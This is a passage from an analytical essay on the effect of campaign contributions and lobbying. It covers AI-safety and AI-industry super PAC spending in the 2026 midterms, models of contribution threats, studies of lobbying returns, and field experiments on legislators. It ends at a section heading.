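When a donor gives $3,500 to a campaign rather than a super PAC, the campaign decides how to use the money. It can hire staff or organise events as well as advertise. *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, found that Anthropic employees had made 302 donations to campaigns by the end of March 2026, worth over $880,000. Bores received $186,000, about a twentieth of what his campaign had raised by early June.

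Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, SB 53, received over $110,000 for his campaign for the San Francisco House seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Public First also supported him. But he had represented the city in the state Senate for almost a decade and was a leading candidate without any help from AI donors, so his vote share doesn't measure their effect. Estimating that effect would require knowing how his campaign used the additional money and what it would have cut without it.

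### Other tests in 2026

The two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, according to Sledge, and over 40% of it went to the Bores race. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Results were mixed in the other races they took part in.

Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) describes three early wins for Leading the Future in safe Republican seats. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto industries "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries two weeks later. In the table, the Texas runoff figures come from the anonymous tracker, the Utah result from Axios and the South Carolina result from Stan.

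| Contest | AI-related spending | Result | What one would need to know to credit or blame the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Republican House primaries in Texas and North Carolina, March | $500,000 or more for each candidate | All three won | How far ahead each candidate was before the spending |
| Democratic House primary, Illinois 2nd district, March | Leading the Future backed Jesse Jackson Jr. | Lost | Whether voters objected to the money or to Jackson, who had served a prison sentence for misusing campaign funds |
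| Four House primary runoffs in Texas, May | $0.4 million to $1.5 million for each candidate | All four won, by 10 to 38 points | Whether the money could have moved the vote by 10 points or more |
| Utah state Senate, June primary | Doug Fiefia campaigned against AI super PAC money | Won | Whether that message won votes for him, or he would have won anyway |
| South Carolina Senate, November | $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Lost | How much worse Graham would have done without it |

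Leading the Future spent more on Graham's race than on any other competitive general election. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races.

That doesn't mean voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Stan reports that most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, including those funded by Public First, which favours regulation. If voters had been reacting to the industry's policies, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. A national swing to the Democrats explains why both groups did badly.

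The advertisements often gave voters no reason to think about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Any effect these ads had on votes cannot show whether the public agrees with the donors about AI.

### Why a high win rate proves little

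After the November election, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White sorted the races by competitiveness and found that Fairshake's side won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losers.

A network whose money had no effect could do nearly as well. Suppose that a favourite wins 97% of the time without help, and a candidate in a competitive race wins half the time:

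Expected wins = (0.97 × 74) + (0.5 × 18) ≈ 81 of 92, or 88%

By White's count, Fairshake won 84 races, and luck could easily account for the other three. The 18 competitive races are a better test, but there are far too few. If the spending raised a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, which would be a good return on a modest budget, detecting that effect reliably would take about 800 competitive races. An entire congressional election has fewer than 500 races, most of them safe.

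The AI networks' win records have the same weakness. By the summer, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of their 26 primaries, and all of Public First's candidates except Bores had won theirs. Two groups with opposing aims could both win over 90% of the time because they mostly chose different races and backed likely winners. Fox News reported that Trump had already endorsed two of the three candidates in one group of Leading the Future's picks.

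Counting races also gives a $150,000 gift to a safe incumbent the same weight as an attack costing many millions. White's *Election results*, which tracks crypto and AI super PACs, shows that the groups had achieved their aims in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91%), but only 72% of the money had been on the winning side. To measure the money's effect, an analyst would have to compare each result with a forecast made before the spending began.

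### Spending that works as a threat

Safe seats can still be worth the money to a group that wants influence over the people who hold them. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) suggests that the AI groups may want "a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to block a law. Legislators may also fear what such a group would do if they opposed it.

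Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan set out a model of such threats in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013). In the model, an interest group offers a legislator a contribution in return for support on a policy, and threatens to give money to the legislator's opponent otherwise. The legislator agrees if:

(chance of re-election with the group's gift − chance of re-election if the opponent gets the money) × value of the seat > cost of supporting the policy

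Suppose a group offers a legislator $5,000 for agreeing to its request and threatens to spend $1 million on the opponent if the legislator refuses. If the gift would raise the legislator's chance of re-election by 0.01 percentage points and the spending for the opponent would lower it by 3 points, agreeing is worth 3.01 points, nearly all of it from the threat. If the legislator agrees, the group spends only $5,000, so its spending records include the gift but not the much larger sum that secured the agreement. The group can use the same $1 million to threaten many legislators, as long as few of them defy it at once.

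The model predicts that a group with a narrow interest will give to only one side in a race and mostly to candidates who are sure to win, because the group wants something from whoever holds the seat. It also predicts that groups that care mainly about who wins will give in close races. Chamon and Kaplan found both patterns in contributions to House candidates from 1984 to 1990. But a group that gave only to gain access to legislators would also favour safe winners, so the patterns do not prove that threats were the cause.

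Fairshake and Leading the Future fit the model in putting money into safe seats while holding large reserves. But they also carried out their threats, which a group in the simplest version of the model never has to do because legislators believe the threats. A new group may need to prove that it is serious, which would explain why Fairshake spent $10 million against Porter in a primary she was likely to lose anyway. Kovacevich also reads the Bores race as a message from both networks to other politicians.

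The best evidence for deterrence comes from crypto. In July 2025, eight months after Brown's defeat, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted, with votes from 102 House Democrats. Fear of Fairshake may have contributed, but Trump and Republican leaders also wanted the law, and 71 House Democrats had already voted for another crypto bill in May 2024, before Brown's defeat. Attributing the change to fear of Fairshake would require evidence that legislators with more to fear from it were more likely to change their position.

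The evidence is weaker for AI. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, weeks after Leading the Future had promised to punish its sponsor. Fiefia kept campaigning for AI rules in Utah, and Lasher ran on such rules in the race that was supposed to be a warning. After the primary, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale.

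These are the politicians who were not deterred. A legislator who decided not to introduce an AI bill, perhaps because Bores lost even with more than $18 million supporting him, would not appear in any news report. White argues that crypto's losses in November have weakened the fear that much of its influence depended on, though legislators may take time to reach that conclusion.

Public First's spending can be seen as insurance against such threats. If a legislator expects an ally to match every dollar the industry gives to an opponent, most of the threat disappears. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called the Bores race a tactical defeat but a strategic victory for this reason. Matching the industry is expensive, however. Rogelberg puts all spending by groups that favour AI safety at nearly $28 million by late June. About $19 million of that had gone on Bores, so the groups could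 not have defended ten legislators in the same way.

The value of a gift to such a fund depends on how many legislators would act differently because the fund exists. A researcher could begin to estimate this by checking whether legislators who face a serious primary, compared with those who do not, became less willing to sponsor AI bills after Leading the Future launched and more willing after Public First defended Bores.

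## Observational studies of what contributions and lobbying buy

### Tullock's puzzle

Companies spend very little on politics compared with what government decisions are worth to them. US farm subsidies came to $22 billion in 2000, while farm businesses' PACs gave less than $3.7 million to campaigns in that election cycle. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, point out that this amounts to about $6,000 in subsidies for every dollar contributed, which can't be a normal return. The economist Gordon Tullock drew attention to this problem in 1972. If political favours were so cheap, more companies would try to buy them, and politicians could charge more.

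Lobbying raises the same puzzle. *Informational Lobbying*, a review written for altruistic donors, reports that the American market for new vehicles was worth nearly half a trillion dollars in 2019, but the car industry spent only $70 million on lobbying.

In 2003 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued that most contributors are not trying to buy anything. Ansolabehere restates the argument in Cato Unbound's *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?* (2013). He divides contributors into investors, who expect something in return, and consumers, who value taking part or want their side to win. Most campaign money comes from individuals, and most of them behave like consumers. Companies are investors, but even the largest corporate contributor of 2012, Honeywell, gave only $3.2 million. Ansolabehere concludes that companies'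 returns are "modest, at best". He argues that if small contributions reliably brought large profits, every large company would give, and many do not.

Studies that try to isolate the effect of contributions usually find little influence on how members of Congress vote, as Kang (2015) notes in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*. Isolating the effect matters because a legislator who takes money from banks and votes with them may have agreed with them all along. Researchers who pooled more than 350 tests from over 30 studies concluded that contributions affected about a third of roll-call votes. Tests that accounted for legislators' ideology were less likely to find an effect.

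But floor votes are a poor measure of favours, because most bills die in committee and an interest group can change what a bill says before anyone votes on it. The threats in Chamon and Kaplan's model would not appear in contribution records either. High start-up costs could also explain why so few companies take part, even if the returns are high for those that do. Only about 10% of listed US companies lobby, but 92% of those that lobby in one year lobby again the next.

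Bombardini and Trebbi explain this by arguing that interest groups offer politicians votes as well as money. They estimate that a politician would have to spend $200 to $400 on campaigning to win one vote, close to the $140 to $280 per net vote that the television studies imply for Congress. About 4 million voters had ties to farming in 2000. If each of their votes was worth $400 to politicians, the farm lobby was offering $1.6 billion in votes as well as $3.7 million in cash, and its return falls from $6,000 to about $14 per dollar. This calculation probably overcorrects, because it credits the lobby with every farm vote, including those it could never have moved. Still, it shows that counting only cash can greatly overstate an interest group's return.

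### Whether companies gain when their candidates win

If politicians repay contributors with favours, a company should become more valuable when a candidate it supported wins. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested this with nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades, and summarised the results in the Cato Institute's *Quid Pro Quo*. They looked at very close elections in which a company had given to only one candidate. Chance largely decides who wins such a race, so companies whose candidate barely won should otherwise resemble those whose candidate barely lost.

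The two groups' share prices moved almost identically after the election. Fowler and his colleagues found the same for Senate races alone, for governor's races alone, and for only those elections held after the Supreme Court loosened the rules on corporate spending in 2010. They also used betting odds on Senate campaigns to check whether a company's shares rose as its candidate's chances improved, and again found little sign of a benefit.

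The study can rule out a gain of more than 0.3% of the company's value, which is $30 million for a company worth $10 billion. If a $10,000 contribution brought such a company $1 million in favours, the return would be 100 to 1, but the gain would be only 0.01% of the company's value, far too small to see in its share price. The study is therefore good evidence that contributions do not greatly distort policy in favour of the companies that make them, but weak evidence about the return on a small contribution.

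*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey, 2013) reached a very different result by studying close special elections, which fill vacant seats. Companies that had backed the winner gained between 1.7% and 6.8% of their equity value relative to those that had backed the loser. The effect of one race is easier to isolate in a special election, because hundreds of other races are not decided on the same day. But few special elections are close, so a handful of unusual cases could drive the result. It is also hard to believe that one seat in Congress would add at least $170 million to the value of a $10 billion company. For these reasons, the larger study deserves more weight.

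Share price reactions to new rules are another way to estimate what contributions and lobbying are worth to companies. *Campaign Finance Regulations* examined decisions that affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving and found no apparent effect on the share prices of the companies concerned. Lobbying may be worth more. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* found that when Congress tightened the rules for lobbyists in 2007, companies that lobbied heavily lost 0.7% of their value over three days and 1.4% over 21 days, compared with what the market would predict. This was a single event, however, so other bad news for large companies during that period could be mistaken for an effect of the law.

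### The $220 return

The most famous estimate of the return on lobbying comes from a 2004 tax holiday. The American Jobs Creation Act let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of at most 5.25%, instead of up to 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) found that companies that lobbied for the holiday saved over $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying. *Why do firms lobby?* (Christian Science Monitor, 2009) reported that the drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and gained more than $2 billion.

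A donor can't expect anything like $220 from the next lobbying dollar. That figure is all the tax the companies saved divided by all they spent, which is the return on lobbying only if lobbying caused the entire law. But Congress already had about $50 billion to hand back, because it was repealing an export subsidy that the World Trade Organization had ruled illegal, and an election was approaching. If lobbying raised the chance of a tax holiday from 60% to 80%, it produced on average a fifth of the saving, or $44 per dollar spent.

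The estimate also comes from a campaign that succeeded. In 2011 Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies formed a coalition to win a second tax holiday, but they gave up the next year after spending $760,000. If ten campaigns cost the same and only one wins, returning $220 per dollar spent, the average return across all ten is $22. La Raja's *How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in Politics* (Cato Unbound, 2013) describes how some companies lobby heavily and get nothing while others spend little and "hit the jackpot". Mazza, who co-wrote the $220 estimate, told the Monitor that nobody knows whether such returns are normal, since the benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to measure.

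Even within the winning campaign, the last dollar spent had less effect than the average dollar. More than fifty companies had joined one of the coalitions that backed the tax holiday, so one more dollar from one member would hardly have changed the law's chances of passing.

Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to estimate the effect of additional spending. They studied 511 politically active companies with operations abroad and measured how much each had increased its lobbying since the previous Congress. Because a company with a lot of foreign cash would both lobby more and save more tax, they used as an instrument the ideology of the member of Congress who had received the most money from the company in the past. They reasoned that a company with a conservative ally needs to lobby less because that ally already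 favours lower taxes.

They found that $1 million of extra lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings, roughly a seventh of the earlier estimate. They treat this as an upper bound because it leaves out what companies had spent in earlier years to build relationships. Their method also associates an extra $100,000 in PAC contributions with $15.6 million in savings, or $156 per dollar. Companies tend to increase contributions and lobbying together, so each estimate probably includes the effects of both. In addition, any company with foreign profits could use the tax holiday, whether or not it had lobbied. A company's lobbying could increase its savings only by making the law more likely or more generous, which would have helped its competitors just as much. So comparing companies can't show how much lobbying contributed to the law.

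In *Lobbying and Taxes*, Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009) looked beyond a single law. Using all US companies with public accounts, they found that a company that lobbies more in one year pays a lower effective tax rate in the next. A 1% increase in lobbying appeared to cut the rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. For a company with $1 billion in profits that spends $1 million on lobbying, an extra $10,000 would save at least $5 million. If this held for larger changes, doubling the lobbying budget would cut the tax rate by at least 50 points, which is more than the 35% federal rate of the time, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

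Selection is a likely reason for such large numbers. De Figueiredo and Richter (2013), in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, explain that companies lobby mostly when they expect to succeed. Researchers also see only some of what a company does to influence policy. A company that hires tax lobbyists may hire better tax accountants in the same year, and in a regression the results of the accountants' work would appear to come from lobbying.

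The effect of lobbying is easier to isolate for universities, because they can't have PACs. De Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) studied earmarks, sums that Congress sets aside for a named recipient. As an instrument, they used the overhead rate each university charges on research grants, which is negotiated with federal agencies and not with the politicians who grant earmarks. Lobbying brought larger earmarks when the university's representative or senator sat on an appropriations committee, which decides on spending. Otherwise it had no detectable effect. Kang objects that the study assumes a university that did not lobby would have received nothing and that universities do not compete for the money. Both assumptions could exaggerate the return. Still, it makes sense that lobbying works best through a politician who already has the power and a reason to help.

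### How a tiny effect can still be profitable

Kang asks how much lobbying changes a proposal's chance of becoming law, which is closer to what a donor needs to know. The data cover 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, including those that failed. Kang followed each policy from bill to bill, since Congress often drops a provision from one bill and passes it in another. A solar tax credit, for example, first appeared in an energy bill that failed and then became law as part of the bank bailout. Congress enacted 45 of the policies, or 8.4%.

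In the model, coalitions from the coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable industries each decide how much to spend for or against every policy. The result depends on the policy's initial chance and on both sides' lobbying:

Chance of becoming law = (initial chance + supporters' effect) ÷ (1 + supporters' effect + opponents' effect)

Kang estimates that each effect grows by only about 22% when a coalition doubles its spending. The table shows how much a coalition could change a policy's chances if no one else lobbied. It assumes the starting point that gives each side the most room to change them, so supporters start with a policy that is certain to fail and opponents with one that is certain to pass.

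| Spending | Gain from supporting, in percentage points | Loss from opposing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| $66,000 | 0.017 | 0.40 |
| $3 million | 0.050 | 1.19 |

On average, all the lobbying on a policy changed its chance of being enacted by only 0.05 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.42. Kang estimates that lobbying still earned the four coalitions average returns of 137% to 152%, because a policy was worth over $500 million to a coalition on average. For example, if a policy is worth $800 million to the coal industry, raising its chance by 0.1 percentage points is worth $800,000. Lobbying that cost $300,000 would make a profit of $500,000, or 167% of its cost.

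These are average returns. Kang's model assumes that the marginal return is zero, meaning that each coalition keeps spending on a policy until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected benefit. The model needs this assumption because disclosure reports give a group's total lobbying spending but do not divide it between policies. If the assumption is right, the first dollars earned a great deal, but an additional dollar would have earned no profit.

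Bombardini and Trebbi suspect that something is wrong with the model, because the estimated effect of lobbying seems too small and the estimated value of a policy too large. There is some support for the estimated values. The 27 policies that authorised a specific amount of federal spending averaged $736 million, not far from Kang's estimate for policies that directly concern the renewable industry. The effect of lobbying is harder to check. Kang also warns that the data begin when someone introduces a policy in Congress, so they miss lobbying that gets an idea into a bill or keeps it out of every bill.

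### The advantage of the status quo

In Kang's estimates, opponents achieve more than supporters with the same money. The 24-fold difference in the table exaggerates this, because it compares effects from different starting chances. For a policy that starts with an 8% chance, the same formula implies that $3 million from supporters would raise the chance by about 0.05 percentage points, while $3 million from opponents would lower it by about 0.1. The estimate for opponents is imprecise, and the difference disappears in another version of Kang's model.

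Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues (2009) provide stronger evidence that it is easier to block a policy than to pass one. They randomly chose 98 issues before Congress, interviewed the main advocates and tracked what happened for up to four years. About 2,200 advocates took part. Policies rarely changed, but when they did, the change was usually large.

According to Kang's account of their argument, supporters of a change must first get busy politicians to pay attention to it. Then they have to win at every stage, from the committee to the president's signature, while opponents need to win only once. For example, if a bill must pass five stages and has a 70% chance at each, its overall chance is 17%. Raising the chance at one stage to 80% raises the overall chance to 19%. If opponents persuade one committee chair to shelve the bill, its chance falls to zero. Opponents can also argue that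 nobody knows what a new law would do, which is often true.

Baumgartner and his colleagues found only a weak connection between a side's resources and its success, and mainly among defenders of the status quo. They also found that the two sides of an issue usually had similar resources, since each tended to include some companies, some citizens' groups and some government officials. Resources can't explain who wins when both sides have about the same amount. The weak connection therefore doesn't show that money makes no difference, and a side that stopped spending might lose badly.

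De Figueiredo and Richter report that corporations and trade associations account for over 84% of federal lobbying expenditure, and membership groups devoted to an issue or ideology for only 2%. But businesses often disagree. Companies spend an average of $295,921 a year lobbying against climate action and $164,991 lobbying for it, according to *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2024). An outspent citizens' group with business allies therefore has access to much more money than its own budget suggests.

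Lobbying may have a much larger effect on a single major bill than on the average energy provision. The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009–10 would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. Economists estimated how it would affect each company by comparing share prices with the odds of such a law in a prediction market. For example, if the odds fell by 10 percentage points on a day when a company's shares rose by 0.2% more than expected, they would estimate that certain passage would cost the company about 2% of its value. Companies with more at stake lobbied more. The economists combined these figures with a contest model similar to Kang's and estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points, and that companies' average returns on lobbying exceeded 400%.

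Two differences help explain why the 12-point estimate is so much larger than Kang's 0.05 points. A provision that starts with an 8% chance can't lose 12 points, and a bill that would affect the whole economy attracts far more lobbying. But the 12 points depend on the model's assumptions about how spending turns into influence, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the bill without lobbyists. Large AI bills are probably more like Waxman–Markey than a solar tax credit, in that companies with a great deal to lose will notice them.

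### Connections and expertise

A donor who pays for lobbying has to decide what kind of lobbyist to hire. Many lobbyists used to work for members of Congress, and clients may be paying for these lobbyists' policy knowledge or their connections.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) separated the value of connections from the value of expertise by following former congressional staff who had become lobbyists. When a senator retires or loses an election, a lobbyist who once worked for that senator loses a connection but keeps the same knowledge of tax or energy law. De Figueiredo and Richter report that such lobbyists' revenue fell by 23%. The comparison is convincing because it measures each lobbyist against their own earlier income and allows for changes that affect everyone connected to the same party and chamber.

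Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi found further evidence that connections matter. When a politician moves to a committee that deals with different subjects, lobbyists connected to that politician tend to start lobbying on those subjects, which they would not do if they were selling only expertise. But they also found that lobbyists who specialise in an issue are more likely to gain access to politicians of the other party, presumably because those politicians value what the specialists know.

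The 23% measures what clients will pay for a connection, and clients may overestimate what it achieves. The other 77% does not measure the value of expertise, since a lobbyist who loses one senator still has other contacts, clients and a reputation. Neither figure shows whether access changes what a legislator does, which field experiments are better able to test.

The clearest lesson for donors is that connections don't last. A group that hires a former aide to a committee chair could lose that access at the next election. Expertise is useful with more legislators and in both parties, and it may be particularly valuable on AI because few congressional offices have technical staff.

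Most studies find that lobbyists concentrate on powerful allies and undecided legislators, and leave committed opponents alone. One theory is that lobbying subsidizes friendly legislators by giving them the research, drafting and vote-counting they need to pursue a goal they already have. If so, a lobbying group achieves little without a legislator who wants to act, and electing such a legislator makes later lobbying more effective. Ansolabehere's essay reports that a committee member is worth about three times as much as a typical legislator to a company with business before that committee.

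### From private benefits to public regulation

Nearly all of these estimates are for companies seeking money for themselves. A company's rate of return depends on how much a policy is worth to the company, so an AI safety donor can learn almost nothing from it. A donor can learn more from how much each dollar changes a policy's chances.

That change is probably smaller for a new regulation than for a tax break. A tax break can pass as a few lines in a bill that most people never read, and the taxpayers who bear its cost don't notice. New rules for AI developers impose costs on a few rich companies, which have strong reason to object. Companies can also point to their employees in a legislator's district, as Bombardini and Trebbi emphasise, while a few hundred donors spread across the country can't offer a similar bloc of votes.

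The status quo will sometimes favour safety groups, though. If Congress considers a bill to override the AI safety laws of New York and California, safety groups can block it by winning at any one stage, while the companies will have to win at all of them. A safety group's lobbying budget should therefore achieve more against such a bill than in a campaign for a new federal law.

Each company that benefits from a law has a reason to pay for lobbying, while each of the millions of people who would benefit from a safer technology has almost none. Issue groups may therefore spend too little on lobbying for public benefits, and the first dollars could achieve a lot. But they may also spend little because they have learned that they rarely succeed.

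Kang's formula gives a rough estimate of what a small gift buys, though it may not hold this far from energy policy. Suppose a lone coalition already spends $66,000, in 2008 dollars, to support a policy with almost no chance of passing. A gift of $3,500 in 2026, worth about $2,300 in 2008, would raise the policy's chance of passing by about one in 600,000. The gift would be worthwhile only if the donor valued the law at over $2 billion. Someone who expects the law to make a catastrophe even slightly less likely could easily value it at more than that, but might also think that $3,500 of technical research would reduce the risk by more. The formula does not apply to paying someone to draft the proposal and find a sponsor, because Kang's data begin after that work is done.

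## Field experiments on legislators

Lobbyists choose whom to approach, so the selection problem also distorts comparisons between legislators who heard from a lobbyist and those who did not. The same problem affects information from inside the legislature, because party leaders and committees choose when to share what they know (Zelizer 2018, *Legislating while Learning*). A few researchers have therefore persuaded advocacy groups, lobbyists and legislative staff to choose at random which legislators they contact.

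### Small samples and different outcomes

Experiments on voters can include hundreds of thousands of people, but a state like Michigan has only 148 legislators. If a group contacted half of them about a bill that 50% would support anyway, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would extend about 16 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Researchers can narrow the interval by adjusting for each legislator's party and voting record, or by covering several bills at once.

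Few lobbyists will agree to leave half a legislature alone for an experiment while a bill they care about is pending. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports four experiments. The researchers worked with a college lobbyist who could not risk ignoring the party leaders, so they had to leave those leaders out of the experiment, although leaders' support often matters most. Legislators also talk to one another. If a legislator the lobbyist contacted wins over a colleague in the control group, the two groups behave more alike and the experiment understates the effect of lobbying.

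The experiments also measure different outcomes. A meeting shows only that an office gave a group some of its time. Cosponsoring a bill, or adding one's name to it as a supporter, is a public commitment, and a social media post is a weaker one. A vote affects policy most directly, but an extra vote changes the law only when the result is close.

### Whether donors get better meetings

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) reports a field experiment conducted with CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members that wanted Congress to pass a bill banning a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO asked for meetings with the 191 House members of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns had agreed to attend.

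Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three similar offices. In each group, they randomly chose one office to receive an emailed request on behalf of "local campaign donors". The other two received the same email, but on behalf of "local constituents". All the visitors were in fact both donors and constituents.

| Who met the visitors | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
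|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the legislative director | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Offices that expected donors were only slightly more likely to agree to a meeting, and chance could explain that difference. But they were over three times as likely to send someone senior (12 of 64 offices, compared with 7 of 127). The 95% confidence interval for that 13-point gap is roughly 3 to 24 points, so we can be much more confident that there is an effect than of its size. Only eight members of Congress attended in person, five from the 64 offices that expected donors and three from the other 127. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

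CREDO did not tell the offices which candidates the visitors had supported or how much they had given. Staff may have assumed the visitors had donated to the member they were visiting, hoped for future donations, or taken donating as a sign that someone follows politics closely. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show that an existing donor would get a better meeting by giving another $3,500.

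The experiment also does not show that better access changed policy. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share of each group, and the House never voted on it. With so few cosponsors, Kalla and Broockman could not have detected a modest effect. They studied only one organization's requests to members of one party about one bill.

Other experiments found less favouritism. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) describes two earlier laboratory studies, led by Michelle Chin, in which congressional staff filled in a mock schedule for their member. The staff favoured constituents but showed no clear preference for people from a PAC or for large contributors. However, staff who know that researchers are watching may hide such a preference. *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* (Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez) used public records requests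 to cities in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access. But the law obliges cities to answer these requests, so officials have less room for favouritism than a congressional scheduler does.

### Calls and emails from constituents

Two experiments by Daniel Bergan measured how legislators voted. In the first, published in 2009, a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire directed its supporters' emails to randomly chosen legislators. According to Magee, the experiment included 120 of the legislature's more than 400 members. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the cost-effectiveness of contacting legislators, reports that the emails raised support for the policy by 20 percentage points, although each legislator received only about three. Such a large effect from so few emails is less surprising given that a New Hampshire legislator represents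 only about 3,000 people.

*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes the second experiment, which Bergan ran with Richard Cole. In 2011 Michigan was considering a bill to require public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned each of the state's legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none. A consulting firm telephoned constituents, described the bill, and connected those who agreed to support it to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill in the final vote.

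Legislators who received 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those who received 22. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear so little about most issues that a handful of calls is enough. The result could also be due to chance, since a real effect would often grow at least a little with the number of calls. Bergan found no detectable difference by party or by how competitive the district was, but with so few legislators, only very large differences would have been detectable.

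Calls may work because they tell legislators what voters want. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested this more directly in New Mexico. They polled 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008, then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their districts. Those legislators were much more likely than their colleagues to vote in line with opinion in their districts. A group that pays for such a poll could therefore lose votes if the poll shows opposition to its bill.

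Butler and Nickerson did not allow for the possibility that legislators shared the results with one another. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2014) re-examined their experiment with that possibility in mind. A larger problem is that legislators may not want the information. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) found in a later field experiment that most state legislators did not care to learn about public opinion. Commissioning a poll may achieve little unless someone also gets legislators to look at it.

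### Briefings by staff and lobbyists

Legislators also have to work out what a bill would do. For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer worked for the Veterans Caucus of a Southern state legislature and briefed legislators in person on randomly chosen bills. The experiment included about 75 legislators, according to an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. They were 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill after a briefing on it, an increase of about 5 percentage points. One briefing covered a drafting flaw in a bill, and legislators who heard it became less likely to cosponsor or vote for that bill.

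The briefings mainly convinced legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, and did not persuade the others. This fits the theory that lobbying works by helping allies.

Camp and colleagues tested whether lobbyists could do what Zelizer had done. They ran one experiment in a Southern legislature and three in a Northern one. In the Southern state, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern met legislators to discuss randomly chosen veterans' bills. In the Northern state, a private college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association of colleges sent legislators information about student aid and other funding.

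| Lobbyist and method | Measure of support | Control group | Lobbied group | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran, meetings, 2016 | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| College lobbyist, emails, 2016 | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| College lobbyist, emails and letters, 2017 | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| Trade association president, emails, 2018 | Tweet | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |

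The veteran's meetings are the best test of lobbying, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. The experiments with the college lobbyist tested something narrower, because legislators in the control group also received an email asking them to tweet their support, but without the one-page research report. In 2018 the control group heard nothing, but nobody in either group tweeted. Even that result does not rule out a small effect. If the emails had made 3% of legislators willing to tweet, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no tweets from 96 of them.

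In the Southern experiment, a legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information as the veteran did, and they cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than lobbyists. But by chance, the staffer's briefings covered two popular bills unusually often. Adjusting for this gives the staffer an effect of 4 points (standard error 3.1), about 5 points more than the veteran's. The standard error of that difference is nearly 4 points, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that legislators trust staff more.

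The setting may also matter. For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues worked with a lobbying firm that randomly chose which offices to lobby in a social setting. According to Camp and colleagues, taking legislators' staff to dinner raised the legislators' public support for an education item in the state budget by 12 points, while lobbying staff in the capitol did not reliably change it. *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, by Sadhwani, Lopez and colleagues, lists Lopez as a partner at the lobbying firm K Street Consulting, so a replication by researchers who do not sell lobbying would be valuable.

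### Why the results disagree

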